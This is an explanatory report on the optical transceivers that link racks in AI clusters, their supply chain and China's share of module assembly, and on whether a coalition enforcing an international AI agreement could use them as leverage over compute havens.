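# Optical transceivers for AI clusters, China's dominance of their supply, and leverage over compute havens

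## What optical transceivers do in an AI cluster

An optical transceiver is a plug-in module that converts electrical signals into light for an optical fibre and incoming light back into electrical signals. A large AI cluster depends on these modules because its chips fill many racks and copper cable cannot carry today's fastest signals from one rack to another. Chinese firms, led by Innolight and Eoptolink, assemble most of the fastest modules. American and Japanese firms lead in the lasers inside them, and much of the raw material for those lasers comes from China.

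A compute haven is a jurisdiction that hosts certain kinds of AI development that a group of states has agreed to forbid, whether it is outside the agreement or in breach of it. The states that try to enforce the agreement against it are the coalition. A coalition would look for goods that a haven needs and cannot make for itself. Optical modules are one candidate, and so is each part and material inside them. How suitable each one is depends a great deal on the engineering.

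### Why accelerators must exchange data

An AI cluster consists of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs) and the network that connects them. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. No single accelerator has enough memory to hold such a model or enough speed to train it, so engineers divide the model and its training data among thousands of chips, which then depend on each other's results. At every training step, each chip uses its share of the data to calculate gradients, which are proposed changes to the parameters. Before the next step, the chips must combine their gradients so that they all continue from the same updated model. They usually do this with a routine called all-reduce, which adds up the gradients from all the chips and gives each chip the total.

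No chip can move on until the whole group has finished, so a delay on one link leaves the other chips idle. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review from Hewlett Packard Labs and Texas A&M University, reports that training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of accelerators to run as one machine. It also reports that the chips' computing speed has grown faster than the bandwidth between them, so moving data can now limit a cluster more than arithmetic does.

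Clusters carry this traffic over two networks. Inside a rack, a cabinet about two metres tall, a very fast network connects a few dozen accelerators so that software can treat them as one large chip. A slower network connects the racks through switches, which forward data from any of their ports to any other. For Nvidia's Blackwell generation of GPUs, *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) gives 7,200 gigabits per second per GPU inside the rack, nine times the 800 between racks. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) attributes more than 80% of a data centre's bandwidth during training to the network inside the rack.

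Most of the traffic in such a cluster therefore runs over copper rather than through optical modules. The modules make larger clusters possible, because Nvidia's copper network links only the 72 GPUs in a rack, and traffic beyond that group needs the outer network.

### Why copper gives out after a metre or two

A copper wire weakens fast signals more than slow ones, signals leak between neighbouring wires, and every connector reflects some of the signal back. As a result, each pulse arrives smeared into the pulses around it. Quinn, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, compares this to speaking in a room full of echoes, where someone who talks too quickly is impossible to follow even if they shout. At 200 gigabits per second, a wire pair carries more than 100 billion pulses a second, so each pulse lasts less than ten trillionths of a second and even slight smearing blurs it into the next.

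Engineers state these speeds per lane, where a lane is one of the parallel signal paths in a link. Copper's reach has shrunk with each increase in lane speed. *Proposed Copper Cable Objective for 400G per lane* (Kochuparambil and Weaver, 2026) lists the targets for plain copper cable set by the IEEE, the engineering body behind the Ethernet standards: five metres at 25 gigabits per lane, three at 50, two at 100 and one at 200.

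Sources differ a little on the practical limit at 200 gigabits. The IEEE P802.3dj Task Force's *Adopted IEEE P802.3dj Objectives* (2024) set a target of at least one metre. Kohli and Teissier put the reach just under a metre, Patel and colleagues at two metres at best, and Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity* at "a meter or two". The figures differ partly because they cover different things. The IEEE distance covers only the external cable between two front panels, and that cable can be longer if the circuit boards lose less of the signal.

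A one-metre cable is just long enough to run from a switch at mid-height to the top or bottom of its rack, or to the middle of the rack next door. Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, the NVL72, holds more than 5,000 copper cables totalling 3.2 kilometres, according to Kohli and Teissier, an average of about 60 centimetres each. Active copper cables, with signal-boosting chips in their ends, may reach two or three metres, but they use more power and are still too short to cross a data hall. A cluster could keep two-metre copper cables if it ran its lanes at 100 gigabits per second, half the speed per lane.

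Fibre has no comparable limit at these distances. The usual single-mode fibre loses under 0.3 decibels per kilometre, or about 7% of the light, according to Kohli and Teissier. The IEEE objectives therefore set targets of 500 metres and two kilometres for fibre at 200 gigabits per lane, compared with one metre for copper at the same rate.

The drawback of fibre is that signals must be converted between electricity and light at each end. Kohli and Teissier estimate that a link with ordinary pluggable modules uses about 13.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, against 5 for a passive copper link. Matching the bandwidth that a Blackwell GPU has inside its rack would take nine 800-gigabit modules per GPU, which Patel and colleagues judge too expensive and too power-hungry. They cite the industry adage "use copper where you can and optical when you must". Co-packaged optics, which put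 the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip, may eventually make optical links practical inside the rack.

### One signal, from switch to switch

On a single lane between two switches in racks 100 metres apart, the first switch chip sends its data as a voltage that steps among four levels. Each step, or symbol, represents two bits (00, 01, 10 or 11). This scheme is called PAM4, for pulse amplitude modulation with four levels. It halves the number of symbols a lane must send compared with two-level signalling, but the levels are closer together, so it takes less noise to turn one into another.

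The signal crosses 15 to 30 centimetres of circuit board from the chip to the front panel, where the module sits in a metal cage. Kohli and Teissier put the loss over that distance at about 22 decibels for a 200-gigabit lane, which means less than 1% of the signal's power reaches the module.

Inside the module, the signal first reaches the digital signal processor (DSP). This chip recovers the timing of the symbols, removes as much of the smearing as possible and outputs a new four-level signal. A driver chip then amplifies this signal, which is too weak to control the optics. The laser shines at constant brightness, and its light passes through a modulator before reaching the fibre. The driver's voltage sets how much light the modulator lets through, so four voltages produce four brightnesses. Lenses guide the light into the fibre, and an isolator keeps reflections out of the laser.

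Light takes about half a microsecond to travel through 100 metres of fibre. Huang and colleagues give the loss on routes of 100 metres to two kilometres as four to six decibels, so between a quarter and two-fifths of the light arrives. The connectors cause most of this loss, and the fibre itself causes little.

At the far end, a photodetector turns the light into a faint electric current. A transimpedance amplifier converts the current into a voltage large enough to process. A second DSP reads the four levels, retimes the signal and sends it over another stretch of circuit board to the second switch.

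Some symbols still arrive wrong, so the sending side adds redundant bits, calculated from the data by a fixed rule, which the receiving side uses to find and repair errors without the data being resent. *Know Your 1.6T Transceiver*, a guide from the network equipment maker Juniper, places this error correction in the switch and, for 1.6-terabit modules with a reach above two kilometres, in the module's DSP as well. Kohli and Teissier mention one wrong bit in a million as the expected maximum for a four-level link before correction, which would still mean 200,000 errors per second at 200 gigabits per second. The IEEE objective for the data passed to the rest of the network is one wrong bit in ten trillion.

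Traffic runs in both directions at once, so every module contains a full sending chain and a full receiving chain for each lane. It also has a small controller that sets the laser and exchanges status data with the switch. Patel and colleagues attribute about half of a typical module's power draw and 20 to 30% of its materials cost to the DSP. Quinn reports an Innolight estimate that lenses, filters, isolators and other passive optics make up another 10 to 20% of the materials cost.

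### Lanes and module speeds

A module reaches its rated speed by running several lanes in parallel. An 800G module carries 800 gigabits per second in each direction, and a 1.6T module carries 1.6 terabits, or 1,600 gigabits. The number of electrical lanes, which face the switch, can differ from the number of optical lanes, which face the fibre.

Juniper's *Know Your 800G Transceiver* describes two generations of 800G module. The older design has eight electrical lanes and eight optical lanes of 100 gigabits a second each. Each lane actually carries 53 billion symbols a second at two bits per symbol, or 106 gigabits, and most of the extra capacity goes to redundant bits for error correction. The newer design keeps the eight electrical lanes so that it fits existing switches, but has only four optical lanes, of 200 gigabits each. A "gearbox" DSP merges the eight streams into four on the way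 out and splits them back into eight on the way in. The standard 1.6T module has eight electrical lanes and eight optical lanes of 200 gigabits each.

| Module | Electrical lanes | Optical lanes | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800G, first generation | 8 x 100G | 8 x 100G | High volume |
| 800G, second generation | 8 x 100G | 4 x 200G | On sale |
| 1.6T | 8 x 200G | 8 x 200G | Volume rising |
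| 1.6T, next design | 8 x 200G | 4 x 400G | Demonstrated |

The stages for the 100G-lane and 1.6T products are based on Eoptolink (2026). In March, Eoptolink showed a 1.6T module with four 400-gigabit optical lanes and said it needs half as many fibres as the eight-lane version. The American chip company Broadcom (2026) announced a DSP for such modules the same week.

Vendors are already shipping 1.6T products built to the draft standard, according to Network World's *The race to 1.6T*. D'Ambrosia (2026), who chairs the IEEE task force, reported to an IEEE mailing list that the draft had won 86% approval in an August ballot, with 185 comments still to settle. In the Network World article, D'Ambrosia warned that the 1.6T label is used loosely. A port that carries four separate 400-gigabit connections has 1.6 terabits of capacity but does not provide a 1.6-terabit Ethernet link. The distinction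 matters when counting modules, because operators often split one module among several slower ports.

### One laser per lane, or a few shared lasers

Two designs dominate the links between racks, and they need different numbers and kinds of laser.

The older design uses an electro-absorption modulated laser (EML), a chip that holds both a laser and its modulator, as TrendForce's *AI Data Center Expansion to Drive Combined Monthly Capacity* (2026) explains. The laser stays on, and the modulator absorbs more or less of the light as its voltage changes. Each optical lane normally needs its own EML, so a 1.6T module with eight lanes contains eight, and an 800G module contains eight or four, depending on its generation. *Scaling the AI Data Center*, by the American module maker AOI (Applied Optoelectronics), stresses the burden on the assembler, who must align and bond each of the eight chips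 separately and may lose the module if one goes wrong. AOI's own product plans depend on the rival design, but the chip count is not in dispute.

That rival is silicon photonics. The module maker buys a silicon chip that contains microscopic light guides and modulators and is made with much the same methods as ordinary computer chips. The light comes from a continuous-wave (CW) laser, a simpler chip that only produces a steady beam. In Marvell's *Silicon Photonics Comes of Age*, an executive of the American chip company compares this laser to a lightbulb. The silicon chip splits the beam among several lanes, and a separate modulator encodes the data on each.

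A microring modulator is a loop of light guide, one or two hundredths of a millimetre across, beside a straight guide. Light of the right wavelength leaks into the ring and circulates there, so less continues down the straight guide. A voltage on the ring shifts that wavelength slightly, which changes how much of the laser's light gets past. Other silicon modulators split the light into two arms, delay the light in one, and let the two beams interfere when they rejoin.

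In Marvell's example, each laser feeds four lanes, so a 1.6T module needs two CW lasers instead of eight EMLs. The ratio varies with the design. Converge Digest describes a 1.6T chip from OpenLight that uses four lasers for its eight lanes. A laser that feeds four lanes must be more powerful than one that feeds a single lane, and silicon modulators lose some of the light.

EMLs still work better over long distances because their light holds its shape better in a long fibre, and TrendForce considers them the ideal choice for links beyond two kilometres. Few links inside a cluster are that long, so either design will serve for most of the connections an AI developer cares about. CW lasers are also easier to make, which widens the choice of suppliers, according to TrendForce's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* (2025). Very short optical links can use a third type, the VCSEL, a small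 laser that emits light upward from the surface of its chip. With ordinary multimode fibre, it reaches around 150 metres at 100 gigabits per lane, according to Kohli and Teissier.

Silicon photonics still needs a laser made from another material, because silicon emits light poorly. A semiconductor emits light when an electron drops from a higher energy band into a vacant place, or hole, in a lower one. Light carries almost no momentum, so this happens readily only when the electron and hole have nearly the same momentum, as they do in indium phosphide and related compounds. In silicon their momentum differs, a property called an indirect bandgap, so the electron must also exchange momentum with a vibration of the crystal. That happens far less often, and most electrons lose their energy as heat first. *Shifting supply chains in the era of photonics* (Takahashi, 2026) concludes that silicon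 cannot lase and that nearly all silicon photonics devices in 2026 contain an indium phosphide laser. Even chips with "built-in" lasers use other materials, which their makers bond or grow onto the silicon.

Switching from EMLs to silicon photonics thus reduces the number of laser chips in a module but still requires indium phosphide. The switch can also reduce the need for indium phosphide in the receiver. TrendForce reports that makers of separate high-speed photodetectors also use the material. Quinn describes silicon photonics modules that have the detectors on the silicon chip instead.

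### The chain from metal to module

The supply chain begins with indium, a metal that refiners recover as a by-product of zinc. Specialist firms combine it with phosphorus, grow the compound into crystals and slice them into wafers. Laser makers deposit thin crystalline layers on each wafer, form thousands of lasers in them and cut the wafer into chips. Ordinary silicon chipmakers supply the DSP. The assembler combines the lasers and DSP with the driver, amplifier, detector and lenses, and must align the optical parts to within a thousandth of a millimetre, or the light misses its path.

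Different countries lead at different stages of the supply chain, and a typical module has crossed several borders before it reaches a switch. Tom's Hardware reports that Innolight and Eoptolink combine DSPs from Broadcom and Marvell with laser parts from the American firms Lumentum and Coherent and from Mitsubishi Electric of Japan. Takahashi names four dominant wafer suppliers: Sumitomo Electric and JX Nippon of Japan, Freiberger of Germany, and AXT, an American company whose factories are in China.

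| Link | What it supplies | Leading countries |
|---|---|---|
| Indium metal | Raw material for the wafer | China |
| Indium phosphide wafer | Crystal disc on which firms make lasers | Japan and China |
| Laser chip (EML or CW) | The light | United States and Japan |
| DSP | Timing and clean-up of the signal | United States |
| Module assembly | The finished transceiver | China |

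## Market share, bottleneck, chokepoint and leverage

A country can be the largest supplier of one link in this supply chain and still be unable to stop anyone from using it. Writers often confuse market share, bottlenecks, chokepoints and usable leverage, but none of these implies the next. A large market share means that one firm or country sells most of a good. A bottleneck is a link whose output is too small to meet demand, whoever controls it. A chokepoint is a link controlled by so few parties that they can deny it to a chosen buyer. A party has usable leverage if it can stop or change what a target does by denying it a link, without harming itself more than it will accept.

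China's large share of the medical mask market gave it a hold over the United States that lasted only months. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, recalls that the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China in January 2020. That share gave China no hold over anyone while masks were plentiful. Then the pandemic made masks a bottleneck, Beijing kept them for its own people, and American shelves emptied. But masks are simple to make, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks.

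Electricity for American data centres is a bottleneck but not a chokepoint. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a typical new power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, up from under two in 2008. Physics and slow approvals cause the delay, not any firm's market share.

Gallium is a chokepoint. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need, and it banned exports to the United States in 2024. (It also requires licences to export indium phosphide, the laser material.) The price of gallium outside China then rose sharply, but Akimitsu explains why a price rise alone does little damage. If an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ%. Gallium's θ in a chip is close to zero, so chipmakers can pay almost any price, and only a complete lack of the metal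 would stop them. A leaky embargo on a cheap part therefore does little more than raise its price, which a determined haven would pay.

Even a very strong position can be too expensive to use. Canada sends more than 75% of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly find other buyers. Yet Fishman cites an estimate that a 25% tariff on Canadian goods would cost Americans about $700 per household. Washington exempted most of those goods, and by December 2025 the effective rate was 3.1%.

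Fishman uses "chokepoint" more strictly, for a market where one country or close alliance holds a share of nearly 90%, no substitute exists in the short term, and cutting off access hurts the target far more than the country or alliance that does it. This definition is close to that of usable leverage, but keeping the two terms separate makes it easier to see which condition a given link in the supply chain fails to meet.

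### How much share is enough

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The index helps rank links in the supply chain, but a coalition cares most about the supply outside its control.

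Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model a dominant country's power as the gap between what a target can achieve with that country's inputs and without them. In their model, power rises steeply as control nears 100%. Power is much greater at 95% control than at 85%, because the extra ten percentage points of supply from elsewhere would give a medium-sized economy a workable alternative.

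A coalition probably needs an even larger market share to have leverage over a compute haven. Suppose it controls 95% of the supply of some part. An economy that uses 5% of world output would need every remaining unit, but a haven that uses 0.1% would need only one in fifty, so even a near-monopoly might give the coalition little leverage over the haven.

### Weaponized interdependence

The best-known account of how trade becomes coercion is "weaponized interdependence", by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). They argue that newcomers to an economic network tend to connect to whichever firm or system already has the most connections, since a service is worth more when everyone uses it. A few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic, though nobody designed them as tools of state power. One is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions.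 It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

A state with legal or physical power over a hub can use it to watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. The United States and its European allies could together cut banks off from financial messaging. Washington was similarly central to the internet and used that position to collect intelligence on a huge scale, but it had no legal way to make American e-commerce companies exclude foreigners.

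Farrell and Newman's account excludes markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure, such as oil. Optical modules fall between oil and a network like SWIFT. A few firms dominate the trade, but a module already plugged into a switch keeps working after its maker stops shipping, whereas SWIFT can disconnect a bank. Cutting off supply would affect the target only as it expanded or replaced failed units.

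A serious objection to relying on chokepoints is that each use gives other countries a reason to avoid them. Farrell and Newman accept much of this. They describe how the American decision to cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE out of global supply chains pushed Beijing to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. Fishman traces China's payment system, launched in 2015, to the sanctions on Russia after its annexation of Crimea. That system now has about 1,700 participating institutions. Clayton and colleagues derive the same reaction in a formal model. In the simplest version, every country that expects pressure subsidises a domestic alternative and cuts itself off completely from the dominant supplier, and the dominant country does better if it commits in advance to coercing less.

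The objection is stronger against repeated use of leverage than against a single use. China has a vast economy and has spent a decade building its payment system, which is still far smaller than SWIFT. A typical haven would have fewer resources and less time. The greater risk for a coalition is that an earlier target has already built an alternative and will sell it to the haven. Fishman advises a state that wants to deter an opponent to let dependence grow and hold the threat in reserve, and a state that wants to weaken one to act at once. Tightening step by step usually works badly, because the target adapts at every step.

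### Compute havens in proposed agreements

A compute haven can be a state that never joined an AI agreement, and so is not violating it, or a member that violates it, openly or in secret. The agreement's terms determine which AI development is forbidden.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under the plan, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that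 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum to train, so a haven could break the ban without one of the largest clusters.

They expect the two leading powers to draw in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by imposing sanctions if those offers fail. For states that still stay out, they propose export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, backed by strong efforts against smuggling. If a state works towards superintelligence anyway, coalition members would apply diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, then use other means to disrupt the work. In a separate reply to the worry that outsiders would race ahead, MIRI argues that an agreement can work without worldwide adoption if the coalition controls advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing.

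The main text of the proposal mentions neither networking equipment nor optics, and MIRI's reply names only those three levers. This is reasonable, since Akimitsu reports that a single firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators. But export controls cannot affect chips a haven already holds, and the haven would still have to connect them. Optics could matter to a coalition mainly in that situation.

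### Five tests for usable leverage

A link gives a coalition usable leverage over a haven only if it passes all of these tests.

1. The target needs the link. Without it, the forbidden work stops or slows enough to matter.
2. The suppliers are few, and all of them are within the coalition's reach. One willing outsider with spare output can defeat the whole effort.
3. The target cannot replace the link in time, whether from stockpiles, with a substitute, by redesigning its system or by making its own. The deadline is the completion of the forbidden work. A rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to reach production, according to Fishman, which is far too long for most purposes.
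4. The coalition can see diversion and stop it. This is easiest for goods that are large, few and in need of service from the maker, and hardest for small parts that distributors sell by the million.
5. The coalition can bear the cost and the retaliation. The cost includes its own firms' lost sales as well as the harm to buyers at home.

### A strong case: extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuit patterns on advanced chips. On the supply side, they are close to the strongest chokepoint possible. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker, which puts the market at the index's maximum of 10,000, and the German firm Carl Zeiss supplies the machines' mirrors. Washington began pressing the Netherlands to block sales to China in 2018, and Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push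 to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* reports that China has never received an EUV machine.

China's efforts to replace ASML's EUV machine are the best available evidence on how long a chokepoint lasts. Jacobs, citing a Reuters investigation, writes in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that a state-led project in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025. The prototype generated EUV light but had not made working chips. The official target for chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can build a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks the announcements are partly meant to press the United States and its allies to lift their restrictions.

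The forecasts may conflict less than they appear to, because making a first working chip is much easier than reliable mass production. Progress on the previous generation of machines, which use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, also suggests this. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, a state-owned Shanghai company has begun mass production and plans about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, though the machines still need more testing. ASML makes 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). If one of the world's largest economies needs this long, a smaller haven has no realistic hope of making its own machines.

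Diversion is harder to judge. A complete EUV machine is too large and too dependent on its maker to smuggle and run unnoticed, but parts can be diverted. Jacobs reports that the Chinese engineers took components from older ASML machines they found on the second-hand market, and that the project recruited former ASML staff.

The coalition loses little by refusing to supply a haven that was never a customer. It loses more by refusing to supply China, which can retaliate with its own chokepoints. China earned about $3.4 billion from exports of rare earths and rare-earth magnets in 2024. Fishman compares this with an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that a 30% disruption to America's supply of neodymium, just one of those elements, would reduce US GDP by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion.

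Denying EUV machines gives little direct leverage over a haven's training runs, because a haven needs accelerators and can buy or smuggle finished ones without owning a lithography machine. Chipmakers can also make fairly advanced chips with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times. Denying EUV gives strong leverage over a country's chip industry, but it limits only the chips a haven could make for itself years from now, not those in its data centres today.

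### A weak case: copper cable

A compute haven needs copper cable immediately and in large quantities, since thousands of copper cables connect the accelerators in a single Nvidia rack. Copper cable passes this test of leverage, which EUV machines only half pass, but it fails nearly all the others.

Chile and Peru mine much of the world's copper, but so do many other countries, and Akimitsu puts the concentration index for mining at 1,206. Refining scores 2,584, which American authorities would call highly concentrated, but that is still equivalent to about four equal producers. A coalition would need every significant producer to join, as well as the scrap dealers, because copper is easy to recycle. Drawing copper into wire is an old and widespread industry. The high-speed cables inside an AI rack are more specialised, and a coalition might delay a haven by withholding them, but, as Fishman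 argues about masks, goods that are fairly simple and need little capital to produce make poor economic weapons.

Customs officers would also be unlikely to spot the diversion, because the few kilometres of cable in a rack are trivial beside what an ordinary construction project uses. An embargo wide enough to catch this cable would have to cover the copper that the target uses for power lines, motors and plumbing, at a cost to the coalition's own exporters.

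## Module makers and what China's lead consists of

Published estimates of China's lead in optical modules range from about a fifth of the market to about two-thirds, mostly because analysts counted different things. Some estimates cover one firm and others a whole country, and they may measure revenue, modules shipped or factory capacity.

### What the shares measure

Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) has the fullest set of estimates, which cover data-centre transceivers in 2025. Innolight gives its own market shares in the prospectus for its July 2026 Hong Kong listing. Zhitongcaijing's *From A-share Stars to "A+H" Dual Platforms* (2026) summarises the prospectus under the company's Chinese name, Zhongji Xuchuang. Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (2026) reports TrendForce's capacity estimate.

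| Share | Whose | Of what | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.2% | Innolight | Revenue from all optical interconnects | 2025 | Zhitongcaijing |
| About 27% | Innolight | Revenue from data-centre transceivers | 2025 | Counterpoint Research |
| 28.1% | Innolight | Revenue from high-speed data-centre products | 2025 | Zhitongcaijing |
| About 60% | All Chinese makers | Revenue from data-centre transceivers | 2025 | Counterpoint Research |
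| Nearly two-thirds | All Chinese makers | Modules supplied | 2025 | Counterpoint Research |
| About 56% | All Chinese makers | Manufacturing capacity | 2026 | Tom's Hardware |

The three Innolight shares correspond to roughly the same sales. The prospectus figure, 21.2% of a $24.8 billion market, comes to about $5.3 billion. Cignal AI (2026), another market research firm, credits Innolight with more than $5 billion of the more than $19 billion in data-centre component revenue, or about 27%. The $24.8 billion market is larger, presumably because it includes equipment for telecoms networks.

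Chinese makers supplied nearly two-thirds of the modules but earned only about 60% of the revenue, so their average module sold for roughly a fifth less than the average module from elsewhere. Part of that gap is probably due to product mix, since Chinese cloud companies still buy many slower and cheaper modules.

TrendForce's 56% is harder to reconcile. To supply two-thirds of the modules with 56% of the capacity, Chinese firms would have to use much more of their capacity than their rivals do. But Tom's Hardware reports that Coherent and Lumentum, the leading American makers, already work at capacity and have about 30% more orders than they can fill. More likely, the two estimates cover different things. TrendForce's is for 2026, when American and Taiwanese makers are expanding, and it may leave out the older, slower modules that Counterpoint includes. A reasonable single estimate of China's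 share in 2025 is about 60%, give or take several points.

All these shares are far below the nearly 90% that Fishman requires for a chokepoint. If Counterpoint's proportions also hold for the fast modules, makers outside China shipped at least 14 million of them in 2025.

If each firm is counted separately, the market is not highly concentrated by the American standard. Coherent is second in Counterpoint's ranking with about 17% of revenue, followed by Eoptolink, and Lumentum has about 6%. (Cignal AI places Eoptolink ahead of Coherent, and the two are close.) Even if every remaining maker were as large as Lumentum, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about 1,600, below the threshold of 1,800. Counting all the Chinese makers as one seller raises the index to about 4,000, but they would act as one only on orders from Beijing.

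### Volumes and money

Makers shipped more than 42 million data-centre modules of 400G and above in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024, according to Cignal AI. Lightwave's *Cignal AI says hyperscaler investment is “radically” reshaping the optical components market* (2026) reports that they shipped another nearly 20 million in the first quarter of 2026. Shipments of 800G modules more than tripled in a year, and these modules now make up most of the total.

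Forecasts for 1.6T module volume in 2026 differ by a factor of two. In April, Cignal AI forecast almost 10 million, which it had raised to more than 10 million by its next quarterly study. Citigroup expects 22 million, according to *AI算力需求快速增长 光模块企业上半年业绩亮眼* (张, 2026). Cignal AI's number may be too low, since Citigroup's forecast is more recent and Eoptolink said in October that its 1.6T shipments were still speeding up. But one bank's forecast is weak evidence for double the volume.

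Fast modules sold for an average of at most about $450 in 2025. That figure is revenue divided by shipments, and it is an upper bound because the revenue also includes slower modules and loose components. An H100 accelerator cost about $31,000 that year, based on the prices in MIRI's proposal. Although a cluster needs several modules per accelerator, a haven could pay several times the normal price for them without greatly changing the cost of its cluster.

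Innolight's lead has grown since the 2025 estimates. Component revenue reached $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Lightwave, and Innolight's revenue that quarter was $2.9 billion (Wei, 2026, *China's Innolight Seeks USD8 Billion in Hong Kong's Largest Listing*). That is about 38% of the total, up from 27% for the whole of 2025. The comparison is rough because Innolight's revenue for both periods may include some sales outside data centres.

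The Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 reports in *“易中天”前三季度营收超千亿* (2026) that Innolight had revenue of 27.8 billion yuan in the third quarter, 172% more than a year earlier. That is $4.17 billion, according to DIGITIMES's *Zhongji InnoLight revenue and profit more than double in 3Q26* (2026). The company earned more in those three months than in all of 2024. Eoptolink had revenue of 10.9 billion yuan, about $1.6 billion, which was 80% more than a year earlier but 13% less than in the second quarter. Its profit fell by 19% over the same three months. Eoptolink says it has plenty of orders.

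Innolight and Eoptolink had combined revenue of about $15 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In April, TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) forecast full-year sales of $26 billion for all makers of AI transceivers. If their sales continue at the third-quarter rate, the two firms would take four-fifths of that. The forecast was probably too low, because their share is unlikely to have risen so far in one year.

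Both companies have also built up inventory, which grew by 88% at Innolight and 141% at Eoptolink between the end of 2025 and the end of September 2026. Both attribute the growth to orders they must fill. The inventory could let them keep shipping for a while if foreign suppliers cut them off, depending on how much of it is lasers and DSPs.

### Chinese firms, Thai factories

These national shares are based on the maker's nationality. A module that Innolight assembles in Thailand counts as Chinese, and so does one made in Taiwan by Source Photonics, which belongs to the Chinese group DSBJ. Source Photonics also has two plants in mainland China and is building one in Thailand, according to LEDinside's *Source Photonics to Expand Optical Chip and Module Production* (2026).

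Innolight has five production bases worldwide. Their combined capacity reached 39.6 million modules a year in the first quarter of 2026. That is nearly the number of fast modules the whole industry shipped in 2025, though some of Innolight's lines make slower products. Its overseas plants ran at 87.3% of capacity. Zhitongcaijing does not break down the 39.6 million by country.

According to Quartr's *Eoptolink Technology (300502) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026), Eoptolink has started up the second phase of its Thai plant and made 96% of its 2025 sales outside China. That percentage doesn't show where Eoptolink built the modules, because a module shipped from a Chinese factory to an American data centre also counts as an overseas sale. Counterpoint Research comes closest to describing the division of labour, reporting that both firms run high-volume automated lines in Thailand and that the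 final assembly, alignment and testing of American orders often take place in Southeast Asia.

Beijing can stop exports from a factory in China at its own border. To stop exports from a factory in Thailand, it would have to give orders to the parent company and rely on the Thai subsidiary to obey. The Thai government could stop those shipments or refuse to. Washington also has influence, because the modules contain American signal chips. A coalition that wanted to withhold Innolight's entire output from a haven would need cooperation from Thailand as well as China, or at least from Thai customs officers. Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer that builds transceivers for American companies such as Nvidia, also has its factories in Thailand.

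The same ambiguity affects the proposed American ban on new Chinese models, which regulators could apply either by ownership or by place of assembly.

### Why Chinese firms lead

Low wages explain only a small part of China's lead. Counterpoint Research compares Innolight to Foxconn, which assembles much of the world's consumer electronics, and identifies Innolight's strengths as precise alignment, heat control and high packaging yields, meaning that a large share of finished units work.

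Yield matters so much because all of a module's lanes have to work. If a maker assembles each lane correctly 99% of the time, about 92% of its eight-lane modules will work. At 95% per lane, only 66% will, and the maker must repair or scrap the rest, each of which contains an expensive DSP and several lasers. Real production has more steps and allows some rework, but a small advantage in each step still adds up to a large one in the finished product. TrendForce also lists optical alignment among the processes that limit how fast the industry can expand.

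Module makers rarely publish their yields, so the best evidence is indirect. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, was 45.8% at Innolight in the first half of 2026 (Young, 2026) and 47.8% at Eoptolink in 2025. Applied Optoelectronics (2026), or AOI, reported 28.2% for the third quarter of 2026. Margins also depend on factors other than yield. AOI is much smaller and is starting up new lines, which raises its costs, and the firms' product mixes differ.

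Cheap labour looks even less important when Chinese makers are compared with each other. Crealights, one of the smaller ones, had a gross margin of only 3.1% in 2025 on modules it develops jointly with customers, mainly large Chinese ones. It can hire from the same labour market as Innolight, but it lacks Innolight's scale and access to the customers who pay most.

Speed is another advantage. Innolight says in its prospectus that it was first to market with 400G, 800G and 1.6T modules and shipped each in volume about half a year before its nearest competitor, though it has an incentive to say so because it is selling shares. Being early is profitable because prices normally fall as a generation matures, and the first maker sells at the high price while it learns to raise its yield. Innolight spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2023, and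 another 1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

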